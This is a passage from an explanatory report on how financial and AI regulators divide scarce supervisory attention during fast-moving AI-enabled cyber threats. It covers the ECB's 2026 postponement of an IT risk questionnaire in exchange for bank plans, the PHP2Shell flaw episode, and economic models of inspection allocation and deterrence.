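# How AI regulators should divide scarce oversight attention when threats move fast

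## What supervisors do with their attention, and why fast threats strain it

A supervisor is a public body that watches particular firms over time and can order them to fix problems. Bank supervisors are the best known, and others watch insurers, power companies, food plants and chemical works. Unlike a rule-maker, which writes one requirement for everybody, a supervisor returns to the same firm year after year, learns how its managers work, and decides what to do about what it finds.

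Supervisors are always short of supervisory attention, the specialist hours they can spend reading, questioning, inspecting and following up. Few public bodies employ many people who can judge a bank's defences against hackers or an AI company's tests of its own models. Those people are already fully occupied when a new threat accelerates. One response is to postpone some routine work and ask each firm for a plan to address the threat, as the European Central Bank (ECB) did in July 2026 over AI-enabled cyberattacks. Whether this improves oversight depends on how useful the postponed work was and what the supervisor does with the plans.

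The term "AI regulators" covers two groups of public bodies. One supervises firms exposed to AI-driven threats, as the ECB does with the euro area's largest banks. The other oversees companies that build AI, as the European Commission's AI Office does with makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. These firms have different incentives when they plan for threats. A bank mostly wants to keep attackers out, so a plan for doing so roughly serves its own interest, whereas an AI developer plans against dangers from a product it sells, and the safest plan may reduce its revenue.

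### Four uses of attention

*The Economics of Bank Supervision* (2016), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog, distinguishes regulation from supervision by the information each can use. In its model, regulators have only "hard" information, such as a bank's capital. Supervisors also have "soft" information, such as whether top management sidelines the bank's risk managers when making important decisions. Interpreting soft information takes judgement, so supervisors can mistake a troubled bank for a healthy one, or the reverse. They monitor a bank first, then intervene based on what they have seen. Monitoring helps both because it makes the soft information more reliable and because a bank that expects scrutiny has less reason to take excessive risks.

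Supervisors divide their time among four activities. Reading reports takes the least time per firm, since every firm fills in the same form. Reading plans takes longer, because each firm writes its own and only a specialist can tell whether a plan is sound or just well written. Inspecting means going to the firm to test systems, take samples and question staff. Following up means checking whether the firm did what the supervisor told it to do, and pressing it if it did not. Following up is probably the easiest to put off, since nobody outside the supervisor and the firm will notice for a while.

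The Federal Reserve's records of examiners' hours give an idea of how limited supervisors' time is. Liberty Street Economics reports that a bank twice the size of an otherwise similar one gets 62 percent more hours. A bank rated 3 on the supervisors' five-point scale, where 1 is safest, gets 66 percent more than a bank rated 1. When banks in a Federal Reserve district fall into distress, examiners take the extra hours from small banks and leave attention to large ones unchanged.

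### What routine reports are for

Routine reporting is the standard information that every firm files on a fixed schedule, whatever the current threat. Much of it goes unread, but it lets a supervisor do a few things that are hard to do any other way.

Suppose a hundred banks report each year what share of their servers run software that its makers no longer repair, and one bank reports 12 percent. That figure means little by itself, but if the typical bank reports 3 percent, the supervisor has found an outlier, and perhaps a laggard, meaning a firm that invests less in protection than its risks and resources would predict. If the same bank reported 4 percent a year earlier, something has gone wrong recently, and the supervisor knows what to ask about. The supervisor needs data from every firm to make the comparison and from every year to see the trend, so skipping a round leaves a gap in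 the data that is awkward to fill afterwards.

Reports can also change the firms that write them. Discussing disclosure duties, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) observe in *Management-Based Regulation* that all planning requires gathering information, and that a duty to gather it can make managers more aware of the harm their firm does. For example, a manager who must count the firm's outdated servers every year will know how many there are.

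The weakness of routine reporting is that the questions were chosen in advance, with an older danger in mind, and the answers arrive on a fixed schedule.

### A threat faster than the calendar

The PHP flaws that came to light in October 2026 show how badly the schedule can fit. PHP is the programming language behind some 70 percent of websites and web servers (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*). According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the underlying problem in 2024 while fixing something else: a request that hit PHP's memory limit at exactly the wrong moment could leave half-built data behind, which the program would later treat as valid. The developers suspected that an attacker might exploit this, but nobody found a way. Problems with a clearer impact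 took precedence. The small team could not agree on a fix, and work stalled and restarted for months.

On 30 July 2026 the security company Calif began an AI-assisted audit of PHP. Twelve days later, on 11 August, one of its researchers reported a working attack that would let an outsider run commands on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. The weakness had existed for about two years with no known way to exploit it.

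The repair took another ten weeks. The maintainers planned to give the largest web hosts a secret head start, but on 20 October, two days before the scheduled release, the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online. The project published the fixes on 21 October. *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026) reports that three days later, intruders ran commands on decoy servers set up by a security specialist at the AI company Perplexity. On 26 October the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) listed both flaws as exploited and gave federal civilian agencies until 29 October to fix them.

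A bank that files its technology risk report every March would have filed its 2026 report before the audit, and its 2027 report would arrive five months after CISA's deadline. The episode lasted 79 days, from the first working attack to that deadline, so it could have fallen entirely between two quarterly reports as well.

By the afternoon of 26 October, the feared widespread exploitation had not occurred and no victim was publicly known, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The decoys compromised on 24 October were configured in a way that favoured the attacker. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) records about 209,000 attempts on the company's sensors between 21 and 28 October, but only two confirmed successes, both from a single address. However, Constantin relays a claim by the Israeli security company Dream that a separate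 chain of exploits had given full control of 25 servers, some of them linked to the US government. Whittaker attributes the good outcome partly to the head start given to large hosts and partly to luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit.

Some attackers also seem to have had a head start. Greig (2026) notes in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* that Amazon saw exploitation attempts from 17 October, four days before the fixes.

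The case shows that AI can shorten the time between a vague suspicion and a working attack to less than any reporting calendar allows for. It also shows that the information a supervisor gets early in a fast-moving threat can be unreliable. On 23 October researchers at Palo Alto Networks linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, but they withdrew the statement two days later. A supervisor that had set aside its other work on 23 October would have done so partly because of that claim. Sophos, another security company, also retracted a report of successful exploitation. In December Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced an emergency or overreacted.

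Old reports would have been useful that week. No annual return could have predicted the flaws, but with a decent inventory of which banks ran PHP on public-facing servers, and which of those had been slow to install earlier fixes, the supervisor would have known which banks to call first.

The maintainers themselves ran short of attention because AI makes it easy to report possible flaws, and supervisors may come to face the same problem. The PHP Foundation says its security team published 15 confirmed vulnerabilities between 1 July and mid-October. Over the same period, the team had to check and discard more than 100 other reports that were wrong, repeated a known flaw or described something it could not reproduce. AI tools help with the sorting, but a person still makes every decision.

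### The trade and its two budgets

In the tactic called the trade, a supervisor postpones or drops routine reporting or inspections to free attention for a newly urgent threat. In return, the supervisor usually asks for a targeted plan, in which the firm sets out what it will do about one named threat, including the resources, people responsible and dates.

The trade involves the supervisor's time and also, though people tend to forget it, the time of the firm's own specialists. At many firms, the engineers who answer the supervisor's annual questionnaire on cyber risk would also install an urgent fix. Postponing the questionnaire can therefore help even if the supervisor does nothing useful with the time it saves. But the same engineers will have to write the targeted plan, or at least supply its contents, and a demanding request can use up all the time the postponement freed.

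Changing what firms must file can save them time while overloading the supervisor that ordered the change. For example, a standard form might take each of a hundred firms eighty hours to complete and the supervisor one hour per firm to check, mostly by software. If the supervisor replaces it with a free-form plan that takes each firm forty hours to write and the supervisor six hours to read properly, the firms save 4,000 hours in total. The supervisor has to find another 500 hours in the middle of an emergency, or skim the plans. These figures are invented, but a similar imbalance is plausible wherever prose replaces standard forms.

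### Rules that require a plan

Asking firms for plans is an old technique. Coglianese and Lazer call it management-based regulation. It requires firms to analyse their own risks and plan for them, without prescribing the technology or the result. They distinguish it from other types of rule by the stage of a firm's activity at which the rule applies. A meat plant can illustrate each type.

| Stage | What the rule fixes | Example at a meat plant |
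|---|---|---|
| Planning | How the firm must analyse and manage its risks | The plant must find the points where contamination could enter and write down how it will control each one |
| Acting | The technology or the steps | The plant must cook the product at a set temperature for a set time |
| Output | The result | The finished product may contain no more than a set amount of bacteria |

American meat regulators began to regulate how plants plan for hazards under pressures that seem similar to those facing AI regulators. Inspectors had long examined carcasses by sight and smell, a method nicknamed "poke and sniff". Faster production put new demands on their time, and the public had come to worry most about microbes, which sight and smell rarely detect. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began to require a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each plant must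 list the hazards at every step of processing, identify the points at which it can control them, set a limit for each point, and say how often it will check and what it will do when a check fails. It must also keep extensive records. The department does not have to approve the plan in advance, but its inspectors can read the plan and the records, take samples and make their own measurements.

This approach is attractive because a firm knows its own operations better than any official does. It may find cheaper or better controls, and its managers may take their own rules more seriously than the government's. Coglianese and Lazer see the approach as strongest where firms differ greatly and regulators have trouble measuring results, which describes cybersecurity fairly well.

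A request for a targeted plan is management-based regulation applied quickly to one hazard. The speed matters because an emergency plan may come with little more than a deadline, whereas a meat plant's plan comes with permanent records and inspectors who can swab the product.

### Paper compliance

The standing worry about planning rules is paper compliance, where a firm meets its planning duty with a document that does not reduce the risk. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012), a paper in organisational sociology, distinguishes two gaps that can lead to this. One is between policy and practice, where the firm does not carry out its plan. The other is between means and ends, where the firm carries out the plan faithfully but the risk stays the same.

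Suppose a bank promises to install every critical fix within 48 hours. If it never hires the people to do this, its practice doesn't match its policy, and an inspector who checks whether the bank keeps its promise will notice the missing staff. Now suppose the bank does hire them and they meet every deadline for the servers on its list, but the list omits the old web servers that run PHP. The bank's means then don't achieve its ends, but the same inspector will miss the problem because the bank is doing everything in its plan.

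Bromley and Powell think the gap between means and ends has become the more common and consequential of the two. They argue that when it is hard to see whether an activity serves its goal, organisations add internal structures to monitor it, constantly reform themselves and divert resources from their main work. Security fits this description well, because a year without a breach may mean that defences were good or that nobody attacked.

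Neither kind of gap requires bad faith. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, interviewed the leaders of 200 nonprofit organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area about strategic planning. Ninety-three had a plan or were writing their first, often because a funder had made one a condition of funding. What the leaders called a strategic plan varied enormously. Some organisations lacked the will to put a plan into practice, and others lacked the skills. These were mostly small charities, not banks or AI companies, so the study is weak evidence of how often supervised firms produce empty plans. But it does suggest that you can't infer much about a document's contents from the fact that an outsider required it.

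### How researchers can tell whether oversight works

Supervision is hard to judge from single cases. A prudent bank under a competent supervisor can still fail through bad luck, and according to Liberty Street Economics, a failure by itself reveals almost nothing about whether the bank or its supervisor made a mistake. Simple comparisons between banks are also misleading. Supervisors spend more hours on banks that are already in poor shape, which would make it look as if supervision makes banks worse.

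A randomised trial avoids this problem by choosing at random which firms receive, say, an extra inspection. The firms that get one are then similar, on average, to those that don't, so any later difference larger than chance would produce is due to the inspection. But supervisors seldom agree to randomise in an emergency, and results from calm times may not carry over to one.

When researchers can't use a lottery, they look for a natural experiment, which is a change outside their control that affects some firms and not others, such as the closure of one regional inspection office. They often analyse it by difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose that serious incidents per hundred firms rise from 10 to 14 where the office closed, and from 8 to 10 elsewhere. The estimated effect of the closure is (14 − 10) − (10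 − 8) = 2 incidents per hundred firms. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that raised incidents everywhere, such as a new kind of attack. The estimate is right only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount had the office stayed open. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the groups moved in parallel before the closure.

What a study counts matters as much as its design. Breaches and bank failures are rare, so many studies count violations instead. But inspectors find violations only where they look, so a supervisor that halves its inspections will probably record fewer violations the next year, even if firms' conduct has not improved.

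## The European Central Bank's 2026 trade and what other supervisors did

The European Central Bank (ECB) postponed a questionnaire about technology risk and, in trade, asked banks for their plans. It did both in one public letter, Claudia Buch's *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026). The banks' lobby had put its wishes in writing six weeks earlier, so readers can compare what the banks wanted with what they got.

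The ECB directly supervises more than a hundred of the euro area's largest banks. Each has a Joint Supervisory Team of ECB and national staff that monitors it throughout the year. Buch chairs the Supervisory Board, which oversees these teams.

### The supervision already in place

Cyber risk was already a concern for the ECB. Its *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025) name two priorities, and the second is strong operational resilience and information technology. The July trade was therefore between different ways of supervising the same risk, and it didn't take specialists away from an unrelated subject such as bad loans.

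Much of that supervision rests on the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025. DORA requires firms to manage the risks of their computer systems, report serious incidents, test their defences and control risks from outside technology suppliers. How much a firm must do depends on its size and risk. Most of this is management-based regulation, since each firm works out its own controls. DORA's most demanding test is the threat-led penetration test, in which specialists imitate real attackers against a firm's live systems. Supervisors select the firms that must take it, at least once every three years.

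The routine report in this case is the IT Risk Questionnaire, in which each bank assesses its own technology risks and controls once a year by answering a standard set of questions. The ECB uses the answers in its annual review of the bank. Even an honest bank can give wrong answers, since it won't report an old server it has forgotten about. An on-site inspector might find that server, and a penetration tester might break in through it. The three methods check one another to some extent, and the lobby wanted relief from all three at once.

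### What the banks asked for

The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents large banks, wrote to the ECB's head of non-financial risk on 26 May 2026. In *Frontier AI* (2026), AFME asked the ECB to delay on-site inspections and the penetration tests under DORA, and to cancel that year's questionnaire. AFME dates the questionnaire to June and the ECB dates it to September, and neither explains the difference. The ECB had offered to consider short-term relief before AFME wrote, so the correspondence doesn't show who had the idea first.

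AFME mainly argues that inspections, tests and questionnaires "compete directly for specialist time and attention", and that pausing them would immediately free specialists to fix vulnerabilities, with limited impact on regulators' goals. The competition for specialists is plausible, but the claim of limited impact is much weaker, and AFME offers no evidence for it. Banks would welcome fewer inspections in any year, and the letter doesn't propose a way for the ECB to check how banks use the freed hours.

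The argument also assumes that finding problems competes with fixing them, which is only sometimes true. Delaying an inspection makes sense for a bank that already knows of more weaknesses than it can repair, because it would gain little from an inspector finding twenty more. But another bank may have a short list of weaknesses because nobody has looked very hard, and that bank especially needs the inspection. The two can look alike from the outside, and both will say that their specialists are busy.

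AFME also wanted supervisors to tolerate more disruption. Installing a fix can mean taking a service offline, so a bank that repairs its systems faster may exceed the limits it has set for downtime. AFME asked the ECB to train its supervisory teams to waive expectations that no longer suited the threat, and to tell banks about this privately because a public announcement might undermine confidence in the financial system. The request about downtime seems reasonable, since supervisors should not criticise a bank for an hour's planned outage when the alternative was leaving a known vulnerability open for a week.

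### The danger of handing over vulnerability data

One of AFME's objections was that the information supervisors collect could be stolen. A list of a bank's unrepaired weaknesses would be even more useful to a thief than to the bank's supervisor, and a supervisor that gathers such lists from many banks creates a single store whose theft would expose them all. Faster, AI-assisted attacks would make such a theft more damaging. AFME therefore asked supervisors to limit their requests and concentrate on aggregate information, and asked for greater assurance that the ECB's own systems are secure.

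How much this would hamper the supervisor depends on what "aggregate" means. The ECB could still find the laggards if each bank reported how many serious vulnerabilities it had left open for more than a month, without naming the vulnerabilities, but not if it received only a total for the whole sector. Per-bank counts would give attackers little they could use and keep most of the value of comparing banks, so they look like the better compromise.

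AFME told the ECB that it was also making a stronger demand of EU policymakers. It wanted firms to be allowed to repair a vulnerability before disclosing anything about it, even to a regulator or a public cyber incident response team. The early leak in the PHP case lends this some support. But under such a rule, supervisors would hear last from the firms that took longest to repair their systems, which are the firms they have most reason to worry about.

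AFME also raised a concern about supervisors who regularly ask firms to confirm that they know about a particular vulnerability. If AI tools find severe flaws every week, these requests will take more and more time for both firms and supervisors. AFME suggested finding another way to reassure supervisors but didn't propose one.

### What the ECB granted

Buch's letter of 7 July gave the banks part of what AFME had requested.

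| AFME's request, 26 May | The ECB's letter, 7 July |
|---|---|
| Cancel the 2026 IT Risk Questionnaire | Deadline moved from September 2026 to February 2027 |
| Delay on-site inspections | Possible, case by case |
| Delay threat-led penetration tests | No mention |
| Tolerate more downtime while banks install fixes | Banks may need to revisit their own risk limits, but no general waiver |
| Restrict requests for vulnerability data | No mention |
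| Announce greater flexibility privately | Letter published, including the relief |

Because the ECB postponed the questionnaire instead of cancelling it, it still gets an answer from every bank and avoids a missing year in its data. If the previous round also fell in September, the interval between the two is 17 months instead of 12. This makes trends harder to read, and it means that the ECB had to start reading the banks' plans with older figures than it would otherwise have had.

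The banks must still complete the postponed questionnaire, and they also had to write a plan. Their paperwork for the ECB between July 2026 and February 2027 therefore probably increased, unless they also managed to put off an inspection. In return, their specialists had more time in September. Buch presents the relief as a way to let banks focus their resources and doesn't mention saving the ECB's own time. Of the two budgets, the trade mainly shifted the firms' hours. The ECB took on more than a hundred plans to read and will receive the questionnaire a few months later.

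Deciding case by case lets the ECB keep the most important inspections, but it leaves each supervisory team to negotiate with its bank. The banks with the most to repair have the best argument for a delay, and they are also the ones that most need inspecting. The letter contains no criteria for judging whether a bank's reason for delay is a good one.

Buch was firmer about weaknesses the ECB had already found. Banks must deal "without delay" with open findings in the areas the plans cover, whether from inspections, targeted reviews or the 2024 cyber stress test. This may well be the letter's most useful demand, because an open finding describes a specific weakness at a specific bank. The bank can start fixing it without new analysis, and the supervisor can check whether the bank has done so. In exchange, the ECB is willing to consider allowing more time for older findings in other areas,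 especially those that would take up a lot of the banks' technology risk staff.

Buch says the faster cyber threat is a long-term shift, not a temporary one, but a five-month postponement suits a temporary emergency, such as the pandemic in 2020, when supervisors also granted relief. If the pressure on specialists is permanent, the same conflict will return in February, and the ECB will have to shorten the questionnaire, find more staff or drop some routine work.

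### What the plans had to contain

The letter asks for concrete measures, with resources, clear responsibilities and timelines, so it fits the definition of a targeted plan closely. Banks had to send their plans to their supervisory teams by 31 October 2026. An annex sets out six focus areas, the first four for the short term and the last two for the longer term:

1. **Exposed systems.** Banks should identify their technology assets, including open-source components and other outside software, and protect whatever attackers can reach from the internet first.
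2. **Faster repairs.** Banks should prepare for more frequent and larger batches of fixes, with enough staff and with supplier contracts that allow the same speed.
3. **Detection.** Banks should watch logs and network traffic more closely for signs of an intruder.
4. **Money, staff, training and suppliers.** Managers should judge whether budgets and staffing are sufficient, and whether suppliers are ready for faster repairs.
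5. **Defence in depth.** Banks should assume that attackers will get past the outer defences, divide their networks so that one break-in doesn't open everything, and replace or shield technology that its makers no longer support.
6. **Response and recovery.** Banks should rehearse fast, large-scale attacks and the loss of a cloud supplier, and share information about threats with one another.

The list sensibly begins with finding out what the bank owns. Without a thorough inventory, a bank could easily speed up repairs without achieving their purpose, which is the gap between means and ends that Bromley and Powell describe.

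The annex offers specific actions under each heading only "for consideration", and the letter sets no common targets, such as a maximum number of days for installing critical fixes. The ECB expects each bank to review its own measures and limits, including how often it installs fixes. This approach accommodates differences between banks, but a cautious bank could promise little and easily deliver it, while a more ambitious bank could miss a harder target and look worse.

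DORA already required banks to manage these risks, and Buch wanted each bank's plan to build on its existing cyber strategy. That keeps the job manageable, but a bank could assemble a respectable plan largely from documents it already had, and a reader would struggle to tell which measures were new. To find out what the letter changed, a supervisor would have to ask each bank which measures it would have carried out anyway and how much money it had added since July.

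### A plan slower than the threat

The banks had 116 days between the letter and the deadline. The entire PHP emergency fell within that period, and the American repair deadline came two days before the plans were due. Some of the engineers supplying material for the plans were presumably also checking their banks' web servers in the ten days between the release of the fixes and the ECB's deadline.

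The request could still have helped banks against PHP. Buch expected them to act immediately rather than wait until October, and she singled out internet-facing systems and open-source components, a description that fits PHP very well. A bank that started its inventory in July would have been much better prepared when the fixes came out. One that spent the summer drafting and approving the document would have gained almost nothing, though it might have submitted a similar plan on the same day.

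For the same reason, the date a supervisor receives a plan is a poor guide to when protection improves. A shorter deadline wouldn't necessarily have helped, since a bank can write a bad plan in three weeks. The ECB could instead have asked for one thing quickly, such as an inventory of internet-facing systems by the end of July, and left the rest for the autumn. Its letter distinguishes between short-term and long-term measures but sets only one submission deadline.

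### How the ECB will check the plans

Buch promised that each supervisory team will discuss the plan with its bank and monitor progress. The ECB will also compare all the banks' plans in a horizontal review to identify trends, difficulties and areas for improvement, and will share its conclusions with the banks. It may add workshops, depending on the results.

Supervisory teams and the horizontal review should catch different problems. A team knows its bank's history and can tell when a plan promises, for the third time, to replace the same old system. The horizontal review can reveal that one bank has left out something that nearly all the others include. But because it compares documents, it won't reveal a weakness that most banks have overlooked, and it will repeat any inaccuracies in how a bank describes its defences.

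Verification would require someone to examine the systems themselves. The letter contains no commitment to test the measures in the plans, although monitoring progress could include this. The ECB usually examines systems through inspections and penetration tests. It has said that it may adjust inspections, and AFME wanted to delay penetration tests. A supervisor that collects plans but postpones the inspections that would verify them is less able to catch banks that comply only on paper. Whether the ECB has done this depends on how many inspections its teams have delayed, and at which banks.

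Sharing good practices carries a smaller risk. Weaker banks may learn how stronger banks defend themselves, or they may learn only how to write a good plan. Their plans would read better the next year in either case, so better plans would not necessarily mean better defences.

Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reports that the ECB's latest annual review found deficiencies at 92 percent of lenders and that nearly three-quarters received poor scores. The article appeared on 20 November, less than three weeks after the plans were due, so the review probably reflects mostly the banks' starting condition. Because so many banks have deficiencies, a supervisor deciding which to visit needs to know which deficiencies are serious and which banks are slow to fix them.

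### What other authorities did

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, issued a formal warning on the same day as the ECB's letter. In its announcement, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), the board says it raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June. It expects advanced AI to strengthen defences eventually but to favour attackers in the short to medium term. It wants authorities to reflect the threat in their supervisory work and calls on the EU to build up its capacity and expertise.

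The ESRB doesn't supervise individual banks, so it had no questionnaires to postpone. It welcomed the ECB's letter, but this is weak support for the trade itself, because the ECB is represented in the ESRB. In its announcement, the ESRB also praised the letter only for setting out expectations and didn't discuss the relief.

Three weeks later, the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which coordinate the supervision of banks, insurers and securities markets across the EU, issued guidance. Their *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) encourages firms to act fast and groups possible measures under prevention, detection and management. Its annex of examples creates no new requirements. The ESAs do not ask firms to submit plans, and they offer no relief from routine work. Guidance of this kind takes supervisors little time because they don't have to read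 thousands of replies, but without those replies they learn nothing from it about any particular firm.

Unlike AFME, the ESAs suggest more frequent scans, tests and compliance checks, warning that periodic checks such as annual penetration tests may no longer be enough. The two positions don't directly contradict each other, because a firm's own tests differ from a large exercise under DORA. A bank might reasonably postpone one elaborate simulated attack and run automated scans every day. But because attackers can use the gaps between checks, the ESAs' reasoning suggests that firms shouldn't treat testing as a routine burden they can drop when the threat rises.

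The ESAs also oversee the technology companies on which many financial firms depend, which DORA calls critical third-party providers. They took a different approach with these companies, keeping the regular oversight cycle but adding AI-driven threats to it. They asked relevant providers about the threats and their responses, then used the answers in their annual risk assessment and in setting priorities for 2027. They have begun to add AI-related risks to their examination methods, and they expect the 2027 examinations to cover these threats. This approach is slower than the ECB's, since some of the examinations will take place more than a year after the warnings, but supervisors will eventually examine the providers.

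AFME had similarly urged the ECB to put pressure on important suppliers. A bank can't repair a flaw in a cloud company's software, however good its plan. EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks' Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026) cites an ECB estimate that outside providers played a part in about 20 percent of major cyber incidents at euro area banks. The ECB's letter makes banks fully accountable for services they outsource, which gives them a reason to press their suppliers. But a small bank has little leverage over a very large supplier, so direct oversight probably works better there.

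In May 2026, before the ECB asked banks for plans, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the UK Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. The references attached to Buch's letter include that statement and advice from the cybersecurity agencies of Singapore, Canada and Australia, so banks already had plenty of guidance.

### Where the review stands

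The ECB is assessing the plans to identify areas for improvement and share good practices, according to its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for a meeting with euro area finance ministers on 9 November. On 7 December, 37 days after the deadline, Buch said that the assessment was still under way and that the ECB planned to share its findings with the banks, according to EconoTimes. This isn't slow for more than a hundred technical documents, but it means that five months after the letter, the ECB had yet to give the banks the conclusions of its horizontal review.

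So far the trade has produced plans, and receiving a plan is not evidence that risk has fallen. Banks may have repaired many systems since July, perhaps because of the letter, or they may have written good plans and carried on as before. Nothing the ECB has announced about the review so far shows which of these happened.

A little evidence supports AFME's claim that banks are short of specialists. In early December EconoTimes reported that HSBC's technology teams would set aside non-mandatory system changes because of security warnings about AI and threats to encryption. HSBC was giving up its own projects, which suggests the shortage is more than an excuse to avoid supervision. But one bank's decision doesn't show how other banks used the time the ECB freed.

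Researchers will find it hard to isolate the letter's effect, even later. Every bank under direct ECB supervision received it at the same time, so there is no comparison group of similar banks that did not receive it. Smaller euro area banks, which national authorities supervise, are an imperfect comparison because they run simpler systems and the ESAs' advice reached them in July as well. The case-by-case delays to inspections create differences between the large banks, but if struggling banks were more likely to get a delay, they would probably have had more incidents anyway.

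The questionnaire due in February 2027 offers the first real opportunity to compare the plans with standardised answers. If a bank promised in October to retire its unsupported systems by January, its answers may show whether it believes it has done so. Because the bank reports these answers itself, an inspector would still have to check them on site.

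## What theory predicts about the trade

Economists have studied how to divide scarce inspection hours, and legal scholars have studied when to make firms write plans. Their theories can help predict when a trade like the ECB's should improve security. Most of this work concerns bank failures, pollution and contaminated food, so applying it to fast threats takes some care.

### Where the next hour should go

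Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, model a supervisor who has a fixed number of hours and wants as little distress as possible among its banks. In their model, the chance that a bank gets into distress in the coming year is

P = Φ((ρ − γs) / σ)

- **ρ** (rho) is the risk the bank runs through its own decisions.
- **s** is the intensity of supervision at that bank.
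- **γ** (gamma) is the effectiveness of supervision, meaning how much risk one unit of intensity offsets.
- **σ** (sigma) is the typical size of the shocks that hit the bank, so it measures how much depends on luck.
- **Φ** (capital phi) is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Φ(0) is 50 percent, Φ(−1) is about 16 percent and Φ(−2) is about 2 percent.

Intensity is s = log H − α log A, where H is the hours the supervisor spends on the bank and A is the bank's assets. Going from 100 hours to 200 adds as much intensity as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so each extra hour at the same bank adds less than the one before. The number α (alpha) determines how quickly the required hours grow with the bank's size. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate it at about 0.6, so a bank 10 percent larger needs only about 6 percent more hours for the same intensity.

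The supervisor also gives each bank a weight W, which reflects how bad distress at that bank would be. It then chooses the hours for each bank to minimize the sum of W × P within its total budget of hours.

The best allocation follows from asking what one more hour would do. At a bank that already gets H hours, it raises intensity by about 1/H and therefore lowers the number inside Φ by γ/(σH). How far the probability falls depends on how steep Φ is at that point, which is the height of the familiar bell curve, φ (small phi). Writing z for the number inside Φ, the good done by one more hour is

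W × φ(z) × γ / (σH)

If an extra hour of supervision reduces weighted distress more at bank A than at bank B, the supervisor can reduce the total by moving an hour from B to A. Each move makes the next hour a little less useful at A and a little more useful at B. The supervisor should stop when the last hour reduces weighted distress equally at every bank.

Suppose two banks have the same size, weight and hours, but one has a 16 percent chance of distress (−1 on the bell curve) and the other a 2 percent chance (−2). The curve is about four and a half times as high at −1 as at −2, so the next hour does about four and a half times as much good at the riskier bank. The curve peaks at a 50 percent chance of distress and then falls, so an hour spent on a bank that will almost certainly fail achieves very little.

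When the last hour spent at each firm prevents the same amount of weighted distress, that amount is the shadow cost of hours. It is also what the supervisor gives up by wasting an hour. A new threat raises ρ at many firms at once. As long as most of them are still more likely than not to avoid distress, each additional hour prevents more distress and the shadow cost rises. A routine task that was just worth its hours before the threat may no longer be worth them.

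This is the best theoretical argument for the trade, but it applies only to the last hour of routine work. If the final quarter of a questionnaire adds little, the supervisor should cut it, but this doesn't justify cutting the first ten questions too.

A bigger difficulty is that dropping a report saves hours but may make all the remaining hours less productive. In the model, the supervisor knows how risky each bank is, and even has private information beyond the bank's official rating. Some of that knowledge comes from routine reports. If the supervisor couldn't tell the 16 percent bank from the 2 percent bank, it would have to split its next hours evenly between them, and a well-aimed hour does about 1.6 times as much good as one split that way.

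Eisenbach and colleagues treat monitoring and intervention together, partly because their data on hours don't distinguish between them. An earlier version of the model, in their working paper *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (2016), separates the two and assumes that both take up resources. In that version, the supervisor shifts hours towards banks with bad signals, even though a signal can be wrong. A questionnaire written for last year's threat now gives a less accurate signal, and the case for postponing it depends on how much accuracy it has lost.

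### Announcing where the checks will fall

The allocation model assumes that supervision doesn't change how each bank behaves. But firms adjust their conduct to how likely they are to be examined, so a supervisor also has to consider what firms expect.

*Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) uses traffic police to illustrate the problem. Drivers on a 100-mile road gain €2 for each mile they speed, and pay a €10 fine if they speed past an officer. Each officer can watch one mile. If the police keep their positions secret, the chance of meeting an officer on any mile is the number of officers divided by 100. Drivers obey the limit everywhere if the expected fine per mile, which is that chance times €10, is at least €2. This takes 20 officers, and with 19, drivers speed on all 100 miles.

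A police chief with only 19 officers does better to announce where they are, because drivers will then slow down on those 19 miles rather than on none. With 20 or more officers, secrecy works better, since an announcement would end deterrence on every other mile. In general, Lazear recommends telling firms what will be checked when checks are scarce or compliance is expensive, and keeping it secret when checks are plentiful.

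As a middle course, the chief can announce a stretch of road but keep the officers' exact positions within it secret. Nineteen officers can deter speeding on 95 miles this way, because 19 divided by 95 is 0.2. Lazear notes that the California Highway Patrol did much the same on the July 4 weekend of 2004, when it announced it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) likewise shows that police who want to minimise crime may do best to crack down on an arbitrary group from time to time, even if that group is no worse than any other.

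A request for a targeted plan is partly an announcement of this kind. When the ECB listed its focus areas, banks learned where supervisors would look that autumn. They also learned that supervisors wouldn't read a new questionnaire until February, much as drivers might learn which roads have no police. Lazear's argument supports announcing focus areas if supervisors are very short of time, because banks that would otherwise have neglected everything will at least attend to the listed areas.

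However, the analogy with speeding is imperfect because hackers look for whatever is left unprotected. Speeding is about as harmful on one mile as on another, so deterring it on 95 miles out of 100 prevents nearly all the harm. But if banks strengthen only the systems that supervisors have said they will examine, attackers can target the rest, and the benefit may be much smaller than the share of systems protected. That is a reason for supervisors to announce broad areas and choose the particular systems to test at random.

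### Watching past offenders more closely

Firms often obey environmental rules even though inspections are rare and fines are small. Winston Harrington's 1988 paper *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* offers an explanation. A regulator can divide firms into two groups, one of which faces more frequent inspections and higher fines. A firm that inspectors catch breaking the rules moves into this stricter group. If inspectors later find it complying, it has a chance of returning to the other group. A firm in the stricter group may then comply even when compliance costs more than the expected fine, because it wants to get out.

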